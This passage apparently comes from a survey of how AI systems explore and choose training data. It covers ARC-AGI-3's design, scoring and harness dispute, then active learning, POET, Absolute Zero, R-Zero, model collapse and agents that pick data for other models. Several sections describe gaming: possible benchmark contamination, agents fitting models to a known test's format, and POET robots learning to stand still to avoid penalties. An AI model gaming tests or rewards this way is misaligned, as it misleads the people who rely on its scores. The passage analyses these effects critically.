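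Simply adding the search tools could make results worse than no search. In translation from English into Chokwe, a language with little written material online, performance collapsed after an edit of about 200 tokens. The editing model then added and removed material for more than a hundred steps, but performance did not recover. In translation into Buginese, the model repeatedly added, deleted and restored dictionary entries instead of trying a better approach, such as collecting more translated examples.

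Huang and colleagues got consistent gains by changing the procedure around the editing model. Their system keeps several versions of the notes, tries different edits to each, and retains the versions that score best on validation tasks. The best earlier version always remains a candidate, so the system can reject every new edit. With this addition, searching helped on translation, health questions, programming and difficult exam questions.

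The editing model could already search and write notes, and the added code let it discard information that did not help. But that code needs validation tasks whose answers can be scored. An agent facing a new problem often has no such tasks, so it has to judge from the retrieved text itself whether to rely on it.

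## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without stated rules, practice problems or a stated goal. A player can learn how a game works only by acting and watching what happens, so the benchmark tests both how players handle new inputs and how they choose what to observe. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 after two earlier sets of puzzles that involved no exploration.

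### Why the makers gave up static puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorised answers don't help. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that scores had risen only from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7 percent. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored over 90 percent on both sets, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

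*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how a model could do this without being good at new problems. A company can ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same type and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any puzzle of that type will resemble some in the training data. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from copying answers, but secret puzzles from the same distribution as the public ones are still in-distribution for a model trained this way.

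The foundation believes that this happened with both sets, whether or not companies intended it. Its published evidence is some reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzle files store colours as digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which correctly match the digits to their colours. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles. But the public puzzles are on the web, so the model could have learned the code without anyone generating more of them. The example also doesn't show how much familiarity raised the score.

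Newly written puzzles of the same kind would also resemble the generated ones, so a twin test like GSM1k would not settle the question. The foundation concluded that private tests must differ in distribution from anything public. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has 25 public games, which serve only as a demonstration, and 110 private games, which are harder and mostly work differently. The foundation uses half of the private games, called "semi-private", to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks.

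### What a player sees

At each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts, so quick reactions don't matter. A language model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not how. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls.

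In a preview version of one game, ls20, the player moves with the arrow keys. To finish the first level, it has to find an object that changes a key's shape until the key opens the exit. The second level adds objects that replenish a limited supply of moves, and the third makes the key's colour matter. By the eighth level, the player can see only part of the board.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from each other. Two games were too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. For example, if each game needs 100 lines of code on its own and 100 lines are enough for both, the games are too similar. This check does not detect resemblance to games outside the benchmark.

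To make sure that levels could not be beaten by luck, the benchmark's makers ran programs that acted at random for up to a million steps, and required that these programs beat no level after the first. They also set a limit of one success in 10,000 random attempts at a level. They allowed more luck in first levels, and random play beats the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

Finally, ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore follows from how it chose the games, and does not mean a typical person can solve them all.

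### Searching without understanding

Random play fails, but a systematic search can get surprisingly far. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that works without prior training or any information about the goal. It divides each picture into single-colour patches and treats each patch as one click target, instead of considering all 4,096 cells. It also keeps a map of every state it has reached and every action it has tried there. If the current state has untried actions, the program tries one, beginning with patches that look like buttons. Otherwise it takes the shortest known route to a state that has untried actions.

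With 4,000 actions per game, this search program completed 10 levels of the three private games in the 2025 preview. Random play completed 6, and the best entry that used a language model (GPT-4.1) completed 5. In full eight-hour runs, the program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the preview's six games. GPT-4.1 is now an old model and its result comes from a single run, so the one-level gap between it and random play means little, but the search program's lead over both is more convincing.

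Much of the program's advantage seems to come from keeping a complete record of what it has tried. In the bandit experiments of Krishnamurthy and his co-authors, GPT-4 likewise explored well only when outside code summarised the history. But the program relies on the same action in the same state always having the same effect, and on the picture showing everything relevant. It also did poorly on levels with very many possible states.

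An eight-hour run allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, far more than a person would need. The preview ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. For the full benchmark, the foundation made the number of actions central to scoring.

### Scoring by actions

If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

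S = min(1.15, h/a)².

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. Suppose it is 20. An agent that also takes 20 actions scores 100 percent, one that takes 40 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 80 scores about 6 percent. The foundation stops an agent after about five times the baseline, so the slowest success scores about 4 percent. An agent that finishes in 10 actions is twice as efficient as the baseline, but the cap reduces its ratio to 1.15. Squaring this ratio gives 132 percent, although *ARC-AGI-3* elsewhere gives the maximum as 115 percent.

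Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or 48 percent. If it took twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would score 12 percent. An agent's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

An agent can therefore complete some levels and still score very low. An agent that completed only the first level of every six-level game, at half the human efficiency, would score 1.2 percent. A perfect score is well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

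Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for hours or simulate a thousand moves without penalty, so once it has worked out the rules it can test a plan before carrying it out.

### From half a percent to saturation

The table gives scores on the semi-private games in 2026.

| Model | When reported | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, rescored in April | Standard | 0.50% |
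| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The differences between the first models were too small to mean much. At launch, models were scored against the second-best of the ten human players, and Opus 4.6 came third of four models with 0.25 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the April rules, which use the easier median baseline, it came first with 0.50 percent.

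For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff read 160 records of play by two models from the spring, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. In one common failure, a model correctly learned an action's immediate effect but interpreted it using a mistaken idea of how the whole game worked. More observations of the same kind would not have helped unless the model had also revised that idea.

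GPT-6 Astra did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Zvi's *AI #197* names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, but scores under the Provider Adapter can rise by only another tenth of a point, so the benchmark can hardly measure further improvement there.

### What the harness contributes

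The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to how the foundation had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 pictures would fill that space.

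OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarises the history when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model generated about a sixth as much text.

Chollet replied that a harness built for the benchmark is unacceptable, but that general settings available to every customer are fair if testers report them along with the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, while Opus 5 had played the harder semi-private ones. If the settings had also multiplied Sol's semi-private score by 2.9, Sol would have scored about 22 percent on that set, below Opus 5.

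The foundation now reports two results. Its Standard harness carries forward the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own system for retaining reasoning and compacting the history. Astra played the semi-private games with both, at several settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
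| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, with different reasoning efforts. When both harnesses use the same effort, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high. More reasoning helps a great deal with the Standard harness, where the model must reconstruct its understanding from notes at every move, but makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with reasoning turned off.

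That headline overstates the harness's contribution. Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score to only 38.3 percent, even on easier games, so most of the ability to discover the rules must come from the newer model. The adapter lets Astra keep what it has discovered.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It compared records of how people and models played the public games. With the Standard harness, Astra finished 137 of 183 levels but only 12 of the 25 games. In 55 of 221 cases (25 percent), it later lost track of a rule it had correctly recognised. With the adapter, it finished every game and lost track of a rule in 4 of 132 cases (3 percent). The comparison is rough because the adapter's public records show much less of the model's reasoning.

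Harnesses built specially for the games can contain their designers' understanding of how to play them. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game, but left it at zero on another game. The foundation takes this as evidence that such strategies do not transfer to unfamiliar games.

Later custom harnesses worked on nearly all the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. They reported a score of 99 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with another model and kept the better score. Nobody independent has verified their result. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reported 99.95 percent for Opus 5 with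 its harness. Scores on public games can't show how a harness would do on the private ones.

Zeng and colleagues' method is nevertheless general, and Astra appears to do something similar unprompted. ARC Prize observed it expressing game mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. In Battleship, Llama needed hand-written code to turn its questions into good shots, but GPT-5 did not. How the work is split between a model and its harness therefore changes from one generation to the next, and a result for one combination should not be credited to either part alone.

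### People thinking aloud

Scores and lists of moves don't show what a player is trying to find out. Someone who pushes the same block five times may be experimenting, carrying out a plan or sticking to a mistaken idea. Liu and colleagues therefore paid people to think aloud while playing the public games. They analysed 144 completed games by 64 people and compared them with 250 runs by language models, some with harnesses.

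People and models both spent about half of their actions simply pursuing a goal. Only about a tenth served purely to gather information, and roughly 30 percent did both. The information-seeking actions differed more:

| Reason for seeking information | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
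| A combination | 0.1% | 35.5% |

One participant said they did not know what some new purple objects were and clicked on them to find out. Another guessed that drawing a yellow pattern teleported the character, and tested the guess. When the character later landed somewhere unexpected, this player tried other patterns and began to suspect that the character's size mattered.

Players who click on something without a hypothesis can discover a possibility they would never have thought to test. The study does not establish that people explore this way more than models do, because over a third of the models' information-seeking fell into the mixed category. If most of those cases included exploration without a hypothesis, the difference between people and models would disappear.

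People also described rules more vaguely. Half of their games included a rough description, such as an enemy "following" the player, compared with 14 percent of the successful model runs. A rough rule can be enough to act on. Models more often recorded exact distances and positions. They recognised a rule an average of 24 actions after first triggering it, compared with 91 for people, but the researchers had told people that detailed commentary mattered more than speed.

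People and models both usually corrected their false conclusions about the rules. People corrected 11 of 15, and models corrected 451 of 593. The models' total may be much larger only because they write down more of what they believe.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Liu and colleagues analysed only games that people had completed, so they cannot say how unsuccessful players explored. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the classification, including for runs by GPT models. The researchers found few errors in the samples they checked, but the samples were small. The one for the purposes of actions had only 30 action segments.

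### What a near-perfect score shows

In March, *ARC-AGI-3* described the reasoning of language models as tied to domains where they had extensive knowledge and training. Astra's results six months later are strong evidence that this was not a lasting limit, at least for small games. The games were private, their mechanics mostly differed from those of the public games, and the model had to find the goals itself.

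As with the static puzzles, a company could still generate thousands of games in the public format and train a model on them, which the foundation explicitly warns against. The new mechanics in the private games make such training less useful, but a varied enough set of generated games might cover them too. Outsiders can't check what OpenAI used for training.

The designers also used ideas found in other games. In the study by Liu and colleagues, one model compared a game to peg solitaire, and another recognised something like the puzzle Lights Out. People drew on familiar games about as often, so this is a normal way to learn, but it means that unfamiliarity is a matter of degree.

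The games are also unusually helpful to a learner. People have solved every game, usually in a few minutes. The first level teaches the controls, and later levels build on earlier ones. There are few kinds of action, and a player who gets stuck can restart the level. An investigator with a hospital database gets none of this help, and may be looking for something that is not there. ARC Prize says that the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

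Liu and colleagues point out that a player can understand many of the current rules from immediately visible changes. They propose games with hidden states, delayed or partly random effects, and rules that contradict common sense. A player would then have to gather evidence over many actions and could no longer assume that its last move caused whatever just happened.

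## Experiments with systems that choose or generate their training data

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 chooses what to observe, but its parameters stay the same while it plays. A system that chooses training data changes a model's parameters, so a poor choice can affect everything the model does afterwards. Researchers have let systems pick examples from a pool, make up their own tasks, and run the whole cycle of finding data, training and testing.

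### Picking examples from a pool

In uncertainty sampling, a model makes predictions for a pool of unlabelled examples, people label the ones it is least sure about, and the model trains again with the new labels. Uncertainty can be measured in several ways, which can lead to different choices. For example, a model might give three possible answers probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 percent for one picture and 50, 25 and 25 percent for another. A rule that uses only the top answer's probability ranks the two pictures equally, while a rule based on entropy selects the second, because its entropy is 1.5 bits instead of 1.

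Unlike either rule, a method called BALD is meant to estimate whether a label would remove the uncertainty. It runs the network many times with different parts switched off at random. If every version gives "yes" and "no" 50 percent each, the picture itself seems ambiguous, and BALD scores it zero. If half the versions give "yes" 100 percent and the other half give "no" 100 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the score is 1 bit because a label would show which versions are wrong.

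In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning strategies for choosing training examples on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. They used datasets that already had answers and revealed an answer only when the strategy selected the example. Active learning had greatly reduced the number of labels needed for simpler tasks, such as sorting texts by topic or recognising digits. Across the five models and four datasets in this study, it generally did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse.

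To find out why, they trained a model on a whole dataset and recorded how much probability it gave to each correct answer as training went on. For 25 to 30 percent of the examples, this probability stayed low throughout. Some of these questions required the model to read words in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?") or to know what a symbol stood for. Others had several correct answers ("What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects).

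The strategies selected many of these unlearnable examples early and moved on to easier ones only when few of those were left. If 30 of every 100 questions in a pool are unlearnable, random choice gets 70 learnable questions for every 100 labels. A strategy that uses 80 of its 100 labels on unlearnable questions gets only 20 learnable ones, and each would have to be 3.5 times as useful to match random choice. Burda's maze agents failed in the same way when they stayed at a television because they could not predict it.

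When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly unlearnable examples, active learning became up to two or three times as efficient as random choice. Removing only a tenth of the pool helped much less. This is good evidence for their diagnosis but doesn't provide a remedy, because they identified the unlearnable examples by training on all the labels that active learning is meant to avoid collecting. What counts as unlearnable also depends on the model. Many newer models can read text in pictures, so some questions that were unlearnable then might now be worth labelling.

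### Games and obstacle courses

Some systems generate their own tasks instead of choosing examples from a fixed pool. The best-known early examples are DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi as well as Go. AlphaZero starts with the rules and at first plays at random. Before each move, it uses its neural network to search possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The network then trains to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. Since the program plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

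However much a program's opponent improves, the game is still Go. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, wanted the tasks themselves to change. Their system trains simulated two-legged robots to cross obstacle courses, beginning with flat ground. A robot scores points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling, and a score of 230 counts as solving the course. POET repeats these steps:

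1. It makes random changes to courses whose robots already score at least 200, for example by widening the gaps.
2. It discards a new course if the robot from the original course scores below 50 or above 300 on it, since the course is then too hard or too easy.
3. It trains each robot on its own course.
4. At intervals, it tries the robots on each other's courses, and a robot that does better than the current one replaces it.

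The researchers also used POET's learning algorithm to train new robots directly on three hard courses that POET had invented and solved. The best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These robots had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, which avoids the penalty for falling. Building up gradually to the same courses didn't work either. POET's robots succeeded partly because they could use skills learned on courses that did not obviously lead to the final one.

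The comparison favours POET because it used courses that POET had already solved. It does not measure how well the robots would do on courses designed by someone else. The researchers also fixed the kinds of obstacle in advance, so POET could vary the stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness of the ground but could not add a new kind of obstacle, such as a river.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write and solve its own programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The process works as follows:

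1. **Propose:** the model reads a few earlier puzzles and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
2. **Check:** a computer runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. Otherwise, the output completes the puzzle.
3. **Solve:** the model tries to work out one part of the puzzle from the others.
4. **Reward:** the model earns a reward for solving puzzles and another for proposing ones of suitable difficulty.
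5. **Train:** the model's parameters change to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and the next round begins.

Suppose the program squares a number, the input is 3 and the output is 9. In one type of puzzle, the model gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. In another, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. Both 3 and −3 are correct, because the computer checks the answer by running the program. In the third type, the model gets several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. The computer tests the program on further pairs, so one that only stores the answers it was shown would fail.

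The reward for proposing a puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves it, except that the reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a puzzle solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and 0.125 for one solved seven times. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles that the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty, which is also what held infants' attention longest in Kidd's experiments.

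The table gives average scores, in percent, on three coding tests and six mathematics tests, before and after this training.

| Model | Code before | Code after | Maths before | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

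The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.4 percent over the two subjects. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems used 57,000 of them and averaged 48.6 percent. This gap is too small to establish which method is better, since two of the mathematics tests have only 30 problems each. The large rise in mathematics scores is more surprising, because every puzzle was about code.

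The "zero" in the paper's title refers only to this last stage of training. All the models had already trained on huge amounts of human text, and Qwen's Coder models had specialised in programming. The puzzles may have taught them to make better use of mathematics they had already met. Llama's small gain fits this explanation, because Llama had little mathematical ability to draw on. The tests were also "entirely out-of-distribution" only relative to the puzzles, and not necessarily relative to the pretraining data.

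The larger Qwen models gained more than the smaller ones. After 200 training steps, they were still improving on coding puzzles like the ones they had generated, while the smallest model had levelled off. The runs were too short to show whether the larger models would also stop improving.

### What the checker contributes

Python in Absolute Zero, like the rules of Go in AlphaZero, provides a check that does not depend on the model's own estimates. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no such check. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the solver, answers each of them several times. The solver's most common answer is treated as correct, and the challenger receives the highest reward for questions on which the solver gives that answer about half the time.

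A majority vote removes occasional slips but not consistent mistakes. If the solver gets a question right four times out of ten and makes the same error the other six times, the error becomes the official answer, and training teaches the solver to repeat it. R-Zero improved its models' scores on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, but as its questions got harder over three rounds, the share of official answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent, according to GPT-4o.

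Researchers have since extended self-generated training to other tasks, including games and agents, as *LongZero* (2026) describes. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one copy of a model describes a picture and writes a question about it, another writes a program to draw the picture, and a third answers the question. The paper reports gains on a wide range of tests with images. *Dr. Zero* (2026) says that earlier systems often do poorly on open-domain questions because they lack varied data and tools. In its system, the copy that writes questions and the copy that answers them both learn with the help of search, which supplies outside facts that a model cannot get by questioning itself.

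The checker also limits what a system can learn. Absolute Zero excludes programs with random results because their answers are harder to verify. A code interpreter cannot grade a diagnosis or decide whether a question is worth asking. The checker tests only the answer, not the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama model occasionally wrote worrying lines of reasoning, and they call for work on safer training.

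### Training on unchecked output

A model can also train on generated text that nobody has checked. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each new copy on text generated by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first. Later generations produced increasingly repetitive nonsense, and by the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits.

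Chance alone can cause such losses. Suppose one message in a collection of 100 is about tax. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new messages. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them is about tax, in which case the next model has no examples of such messages to learn from. If each generation trains only on the output of the one before, the chance that the subject has disappeared after ten generations is about 84 percent.

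In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that developers usually add generated data to their existing data instead of replacing it. They tested both practices on models of text, images and molecules. Errors kept growing when generated data replaced the old data, but not when the old data was kept.

They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. If the error after training once on real data is 1, the error after ten generations is 10 when each generation's output replaces the previous data. When all the data accumulates in equal batches, the error after ten generations is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55, and it never exceeds about 1.65 however many generations follow. With accumulation, the original message in the tax example would still be in the collection.

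The two papers are compatible, since Shumailov and colleagues had also found only minor deterioration when they kept 10 percent of the original data. But an error of 1.55 is still worse than 1, so the generated data did limited harm in this example. Keeping the real data prevents collapse, but generated data needs something more, such as a checker, to be useful.

A checker can reject wrong answers but cannot restore a subject that the model has stopped producing. Absolute Zero reduces this risk by storing every valid puzzle and telling the model to write new ones that differ from the examples it is shown.

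### Agents that choose data for another model

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on nearly the whole process of improving another model. An agent starts with an open model of 3 to 7 billion parameters. It searches the public datasets on Hugging Face and chooses up to 40,000 examples and a few training settings, and fixed software does the training. The trained model is then tested on mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. The agent receives the scores and the model's wrong answers, revises its notes, and begins the next of five rounds. The final scores come from questions the agent never sees.

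The agents were Claude Code with Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and CheetahClaw with DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each run, the researchers took the version of the model that did best on the feedback tests. On the final tests, these versions gained an average of 2.3 points with Claude Code and 0.6 with Codex, and lost 0.3 with CheetahClaw. About three quarters of Claude Code's gain came from one of the three models, Ministral-3-3B. That model's score in medicine rose from 23.7 to 38.5 percent, partly because it learned to end its answers with the letter of an option, which it had often failed to do.

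In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, performance peaked before the last round. In one run with Claude Code, the third round produced a model at least as good as the original in every subject, but the models from the next two rounds were worse at mathematics.

To find out whether agents had consistent preferences, the researchers compared their lists of datasets using the Jaccard measure, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two runs that each use eight datasets, the measure is 3/13, or 0.23, if they have three in common and 1/15, or 0.07, if they have one in common. The average was 0.24 for two runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents.

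The overlap between the datasets used by two runs of the same agent was 0.23 when the runs trained the same model and 0.25 when they trained different models. If the agents had matched their datasets to the model, the overlap should have been higher for the same model. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the agents did not adapt to the target model. That is reasonable for the choice of datasets, but the measure ignores which examples an agent took from a dataset and how many. An overlap of about 0.24 also means that runs of the same agent mostly used different datasets.

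A yoked comparison, like the ones with people and kittens, would test adaptation more directly. Researchers could train a second model on the examples an agent had chosen while working on the first. If the second model did as well as the first, fitting the data to the first model would have added nothing.

In 49 of the 50 rounds that the researchers logged, the agent chose data without opening a single example in full, although it could see previews. In a separate experiment, agents searched for datasets as before, but a person reviewed the examples and decided which to use. The table compares average scores over the five subjects, in percent.

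| Model | Before training | Best agent | Person choosing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 26.9 | 32.2 | 39.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.5 | 38.7 | 39.7 |

The person had a large advantage over the agents only with Ministral, mostly because of mathematics, where the person's choices raised the score from 39 to 66 percent and every agent's choices lowered it. Human selection also involved trade-offs, because the person's choices lowered Ministral's science score from 28 to 20 percent.

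An agent's preferences may also come partly from its harness. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran in each of the three harnesses, Qwen3-4B gained 4.3 points under Codex, 2.6 under Claude Code and 0.2 under CheetahClaw. Each result came from a single run, and in the main experiment, repeating the training with a different random seed typically changed a subject's score by one to three points.

### Data aimed at failures

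In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of adaptation. Their agents had ten hours and one GPU to raise a small model's score on a given benchmark. In the first two hours, the agents mostly matched the benchmark's format and looked for similar public data. Later they wrote more examples of their own and spent more time diagnosing the model's mistakes. One agent training a model for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, created examples about travel advice and safety in several languages after finding that the model was weak in those areas.

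The agents get this procedure from AutoTrainess, which gives them instructions and tools based on the experience of human engineers. After each test, an agent has to list the main kinds of failure and state whether the data, the training or the prompt format caused them. When the researchers removed the evaluation part of these instructions, the agent working on HealthBench kept its data and mostly tried new random seeds and training settings. Removing this part also lowered the average score of one of the small models over seven benchmarks from 32.6 to 24.0.

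Across all four small models, GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness averaged 26.9 with the full instructions and 23.2 without any. The companies' own tuned versions of those models averaged 51.1, but the companies were not limited to ten hours on one processor.

The agents in ParetoRSI-Gym also responded to failures. In one run, Claude Code chose short solutions to mathematics problems because more of them fitted into its limit on training text, and the model's mathematics score fell by 20 points. In the next round, the agent chose examples with long reasoning, and the score recovered with a seventh as many examples. An agent can correct a mistake within a run and still return to the same datasets whichever model it is training.

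### Tasks that nobody had in view

AutoTrainess scores each model on the benchmark its agent was trying to improve. Using data that resembled the benchmark and changing the prompt format were among the choices most often followed by a better score. These results show that an agent can prepare a model for a known test, but not whether the model improved at anything else.

ParetoRSI-Gym rejects training examples that share long phrases with its hidden final questions. But in four of the five subjects, the feedback questions and the final questions come from the same benchmark. Agents receive a warning that teaching the answer format won't help on the final test, yet Ministral's gain in medicine came partly from learning that format, because the hidden questions used it too.

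Only the code task takes its feedback from one benchmark, MBPP+, and its final score from another, HumanEval+. Claude Code raised the final score by 6.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 12.6 for Ministral. This is better evidence that chosen data can help beyond the test used to choose it, but both benchmarks consist of short Python exercises.

In Absolute Zero, the model received no benchmark scores while writing puzzles, so it could not tailor them to the tests. Its gains in mathematics are therefore the strongest evidence here that self-generated data can help with tasks outside the subject of that data. The researchers still chose programming puzzles because earlier work had found that training on code improves reasoning, and they chose established benchmarks to measure the effect. A harder test would use problems that other people wrote after training ended, in subjects that neither the model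 nor the researchers knew about in advance.
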